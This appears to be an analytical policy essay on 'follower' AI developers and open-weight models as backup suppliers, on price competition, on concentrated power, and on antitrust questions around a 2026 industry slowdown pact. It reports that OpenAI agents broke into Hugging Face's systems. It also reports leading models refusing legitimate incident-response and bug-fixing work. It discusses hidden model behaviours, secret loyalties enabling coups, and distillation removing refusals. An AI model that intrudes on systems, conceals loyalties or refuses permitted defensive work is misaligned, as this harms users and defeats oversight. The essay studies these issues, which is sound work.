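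IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says the central danger is that defenders will fail to keep up, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer barriers. The Next Web reports a disagreement over this between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and SaferAI's Papadatos. Delangue thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Delangue's point holds best for defences that one company can update for everyone, but Papadatos is right about the many systems that each owner has to maintain.

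If a capability must never become freely available, every developer that reaches it has to keep it restricted, however long the lag. A longer lag only postpones each developer's decision about whether to do so. Just Security similarly argues that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open models.

More developers also have to cooperate as time passes. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, and each operation costs what it did for DeepSeek V3, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than $1 million to reach three years later. Permanently preventing its spread would then depend on cooperation from thousands of organisations, or on control over something other than the cost of training, such as data, chips or laboratory materials.

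A more achievable aim is to delay the first release without safeguards until a defence is ready, which could take a year or more for a vaccine and several years for hospital computers. The lags measured in hacking are too short for either, so followers would have to hold back models they could already release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but only for two weeks.

Holding back a capability is probably easier to justify in biology than in computer security. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, and developers can filter much of the material about them out of the training data without making the model much worse at other tasks. But removing knowledge of software flaws would make a model worse at finding and fixing them, which is ordinary work for programmers.

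## Followers as backup suppliers and a check on monopoly

The openness that makes followers' models useful to attackers also helps people who can't get what they need from a leader. A company can switch to a follower's model if a leader refuses its request or a government blocks the leader's product. Researchers can examine downloaded weights without permission. As long as several organisations have capable AI, it is also harder for one company or government to set the price of AI or decide alone who may use it.

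### When a leader's model is unavailable

Hugging Face needed a substitute for the leading models in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder planted malicious code in a dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

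Fortune (2026) identified the leading models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face advised companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, and Boudier (2026) turned this advice into a practical guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack*. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it did not present the incident as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

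GLM-5.2 was useful mainly because its weights were public and it refused less than Claude did. A leader could offer the same by publishing an open-weight model, as OpenAI did in 2025, or by giving approved investigators a less restricted version of a closed one. But a company under attack may not be able to wait for approval, and no leader lets the public download its best model. Followers met this need because they supply most of the strong open-weight models.

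In posts that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, David Sacks argued more broadly that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Like OpenAI's clause about rivals, his argument makes sense only for help that anyone can already get from a downloaded model. It also shows a drawback of backup suppliers, since a follower with weak safeguards gives people a reason to demand that the leaders weaken theirs.

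The US government made a leading model unavailable in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government issued an export-control order requiring the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to an Anthropic post quoted by Willison (2026).

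Few customers needed a follower during those two and a half weeks, because Anthropic's older models still worked and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. Followers would have mattered much more if the order had covered every American leader. Users abroad would then have had only foreign developers' models and any weights they had already downloaded.

A simple calculation shows why the kind of backup matters. Suppose each of n suppliers is unavailable with probability q, independently of the others, and that with probability c a single event, such as a government order, stops them all. The chance that a customer has no supplier is

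c + (1 − c)·qⁿ.

As an invented example, if each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable on its own (q) and there is a 2 percent chance that an order cuts off all of them (c), the chance of having no supplier is 6.9 percent with one supplier and 2.01 percent with three. Adding more suppliers of the same kind barely helps, because the order would cut them off too. Adding a fourth supplier beyond the order's reach, also with a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, cuts the risk to 0.1 percent. This is why a foreign follower or a downloaded model can be a better backup than another American API.

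### Whether copied models fail together

If followers copy the leaders, their models might have the same weaknesses as the ones they replace, though evidently not every weakness carries over. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did work that Claude had refused, even though Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude. This fits the distillation experiments described earlier, in which student models often lost their refusals.

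Shared mistakes are more likely. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did highly accurate models from different companies with different architectures. Distillation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Developers also train on much of the same public text, which probably contributes.

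Shared mistakes matter most to someone who uses a follower's model to check a leader's answers. Suppose each model is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent of questions. If the second model were wrong on half of the questions that the first got wrong, both would be wrong on 5 percent, and agreement between them would be much less reassuring. Shared mistakes matter less to a customer replacing a model that is offline, because the original model made them too.

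A popular open-weight model can also become a single point of failure. If many companies build on the same base model, they may all inherit a hidden flaw from it, and subliminal learning could spread further flaws among them. The number of suppliers then overstates their variety. A customer looking for a backup would do better to ask who trained the base model and on what data, although followers seldom publish the data.

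### A new dependence on Chinese weights

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. After Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. The chairs think that open-weight models are part of a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away. *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the findings under a headline accusing China of trying to get companies "addicted".

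IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two of the companies investigated use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

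The comparison with Huawei fits only partly. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on Airbnb's servers, and running it in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Airbnb could, however, lose access to the next version. Alibaba already keeps some of its Qwen models behind an API, and if it stopped publishing weights altogether, Airbnb's model would still work while it gradually became outdated, which would give the company time to switch. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, relays the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models once they had become established would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's six months for one model is much shorter, but thousands of government offices and small firms would have fewer engineers to do the work.

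Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. The chairs warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For instance, a model could write insecure code only for certain customers. A company that holds the weights can test for this as often as it likes, but no test can yet rule it out. American models could have the same kind of flaw, though their developers would be easier to investigate or sue.

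The chairs' main remedy is to add another follower by having the United States develop downloadable models that match the price and performance of Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, but Ergo was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's best open-weight model. The opposite approach would be to restrict supply. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A ban on Chinese weights would protect users from one source of hidden flaws, but it would also remove the kind of backup that Hugging Face had just used.

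### What outsiders can learn from weights

A researcher who sends requests to an API sees only what the model writes. With the weights, the researcher can record the internal activity behind each answer, change it and see the effect. The researcher can also retrain the model, or repeat an experiment years later on the same version. This work doesn't require the goodwill of the developer, who can otherwise limit what evaluators see or publish.

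Özcan and colleagues count research among the main benefits of open weights. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, and five of its ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. These figures indicate wide use but don't measure how many safety problems users found. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of the economic and social benefits is limited, so they infer some of these benefits from studies of open science and open-source software.

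If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, outside researchers who rely on followers' models can't study it until a follower catches up, by which time the leader may have been selling its model for half a year. Even then, the weights alone don't show which training examples caused the behaviour. Followers' models are therefore best for studying problems that persist from one generation to the next, such as how easily further training removes refusals. To study problems that are new at the frontier, outside researchers still need access to the leaders' models.

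### What followers do to prices

In its account of a May 2024 workshop on AI competition, the Department of Justice warned that concentration in AI markets could harm competition and innovation. Followers limit what leaders can charge. If a follower's model can do a job, a leader can charge no more than the follower's price plus what the leader's higher quality is worth to the customer. If the follower's model is open-weight, several hosting companies can compete to run it, which keeps the follower's price near the cost of the computing.

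Thompson (2026) stresses in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, however, that running a model is not free. A company that downloads a model's weights avoids the one-time cost of research, but it still pays for computing each time it answers a customer. Prices per token can also be misleading, because models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A job with a million tokens of each would cost $18 with Kimi and $35 with Sol. But if Kimi needed 2.1 times as many output tokens to reach the same answer, the two would cost about the same. Thompson cites reports that Kimi does use significantly more tokens, enough to cancel its price advantage.

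Followers therefore limit prices most for routine work, such as Airbnb's support summaries, where a slightly older model is good enough. They have little effect on the price of work that only the newest model can do. Customers pay Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year even though strong Chinese models are free to download, so many evidently think the leaders' models are worth paying for. Sacks calls the leading closed developers a duopoly in revenue. A leader's income pays for its next model, so followers can hold down the price of today's AI without stopping the leaders from pulling ahead.

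### Concentrated power

Some people worry less about prices than about a small group using AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. A would-be dictator has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and these people can refuse. AI systems that do their jobs might not. Davidson and colleagues describe three things that would make a coup easier:

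- A head of government or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that armies and ministries later use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Followers mainly reduce the risk of one group having exclusive access to powerful AI. If other companies, courts and parliaments have AI of similar ability, that group is less likely to outwit them all. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Open weights could also help outsiders look for secret loyalties in models, although the limits of current tests apply here too.

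In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) make a related argument about merging Western AI development into one national project. They find that a merger could either improve or worsen racing and security. It would end the race between Western companies, but it could intensify the one with China. A single project might guard its secrets better, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. Merging would more clearly concentrate power, because separate companies and the government can check one another in a way that the departments of one project can't. Mostly for this reason, they tentatively think centralising would be a mistake.

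This argument supports having several strong developers, but not necessarily followers that are months behind. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a constant lag can turn into a huge difference in ability. Gan's scenario, which was built to study racing, can illustrate this. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the scenario to 1 at the end, where AI surpasses human scientists. A developer at full speed reaches level F after

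t = (12 / ln 2) · ln[1 + 2.03·(1 − 10^−F)]

months, which comes to 18 months for F = 1. Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same stages six months later. When the leader has been going for six months, it is at 0.10 and the follower is at 0. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is only at 0.29. A developer three months behind would be at 0.49, and one that was a month behind would be at 0.75.

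The curve is based on assumptions rather than data, including the generous one that the follower has as much computing power at each stage as the leader had. Even on that assumption, a follower six months behind would be a weak check during the most dangerous months, and much weaker than another leader a few weeks behind. A follower's model could still help with defence, because an institution may be able to spot a suspicious order or doctored software with a weaker AI than the one that produced it. But this can't be counted on against a system that surpasses human scientists.

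Having several suppliers can also weaken a company's power to refuse a government's demands. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to provide a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon could not simply have turned to another, but a private company would have had a veto over a government. Open-weight models weaken that power further, because a government can remove the model's refusals itself. Followers therefore protect better against domination by one company than against misuse of AI by a state that already has soldiers and police.

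More rivals can also make racing worse. In Gan's model, two equal companies would each spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, three would each spend 50 percent, and four or five would each spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. Those companies start level, however. A follower well behind the leaders adds less pressure and still gives customers an alternative. This is the strongest argument for a second tier that stays behind, but it holds only if the lag stays short enough for the alternative to be useful.

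### Why an agreed slowdown can look like a cartel

Price-fixing makes customers pay more. If AI companies agree to slow down, their customers get worse models than they would have under competition. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn plain price-fixing without considering justifications, but judge many other arrangements by a "rule of reason", under which they compare how much an agreement harms competition with how much it helps.

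Safety is an awkward defence under this rule because it isn't a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An AI slowdown differs in one respect, since a catastrophe could destroy the market itself, but no court has ruled on that argument.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies largely made their agreement on September 12. That day Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon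 Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded that they agreed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations, and Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Under their theory, OpenAI's pause in August would be lawful, but a joint promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause would not.

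The public record supports the lawsuit only weakly. Several executives endorsed an essay on the same day, but that does not show that they promised one another anything, and Anthropic had carried on in August while OpenAI paused. Private talks could provide stronger evidence. On September 15, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with its top competitors on steps to address safety problems. Whether that was risky would depend on what they discussed, because sharing a method for detecting a deceptive model is very different from agreeing when to release the next one.

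The subscribers would also have to show harm. Gan notes that a limit on research would free computing power for customers, who might get faster or cheaper service from existing models while waiting longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall. It does support treating a rule about the pace of research differently from an agreement about prices or output.

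### Guidance or an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby and picked the panel itself, so this is not a survey of the profession. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out. Another doubted that the law lets authorities trade competition against safety, and preferred guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute. A third thought the companies' incentives were so poor that the government should regulate AI directly instead.

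The experts preferred the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter suits a joint testing programme with clear limits better than an open-ended slowdown whose terms might change each month. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. New general guidance may also come, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

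*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as running joint safety tests and sharing information about dangers. If lawyers advise companies not to share what they find, a company may learn about a problem only when its own model develops it.

Officials have been suspicious of the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom to agree on limits. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to keep rivals out. Critics of big business agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the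 AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise its own antitrust concerns, though a shared standard for audits is much easier to defend in court than a shared speed limit.

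### Followers outside the agreement

A cartel works only if customers have no other supplier. If the leaders slowed down to save money and keep prices high, followers outside the agreement would catch up and take their customers. In the example used earlier, a follower four months behind that does half of its own research catches up 5.5 months after the leader stops, and the leaders could then no longer charge extra for better models. Outsiders therefore make a sham slowdown unprofitable fairly quickly, so leaders that slow down anyway are making a real sacrifice.

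The same 5.5-month lag limits what a sincere slowdown by the leaders can achieve, because once the follower catches up, it can go further with whatever safeguards it chooses. No length of lag fully satisfies both competition authorities, who want the follower to be strong enough to discipline the leaders, and safety researchers, who want it to be too weak to undo the leaders' restraint.

Bringing followers into the agreement protects the slowdown but makes it look more like a cartel. The White House accord already includes Meta and SpaceXAI, though not Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese developer. If a later accord also limited speed, customers who wanted faster progress would have to rely on those outsiders. The agreement would look even more like a cartel if the leaders also persuaded the government to ban open-weight models, as Sacks accuses them of wanting. There are safety reasons to restrict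 some open-weight models, so asking for a ban would not prove bad faith, but the leaders would profit from the ban whatever their motives.

A safety agreement would be easier to tell from a cartel if the companies left prices alone, published their standards, set an end date and let followers catch up to the frontier without restriction. The leaders would give up the most by accepting the last term, so it would be the best sign of good faith, but it would also leave more companies at the same level when the slowdown ended. A public law with the same limits would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since the subscribers themselves accept that companies may ask for regulation. The law still could not bind Moonshot, which would continue to check the leaders' prices and limit how long they could wait.
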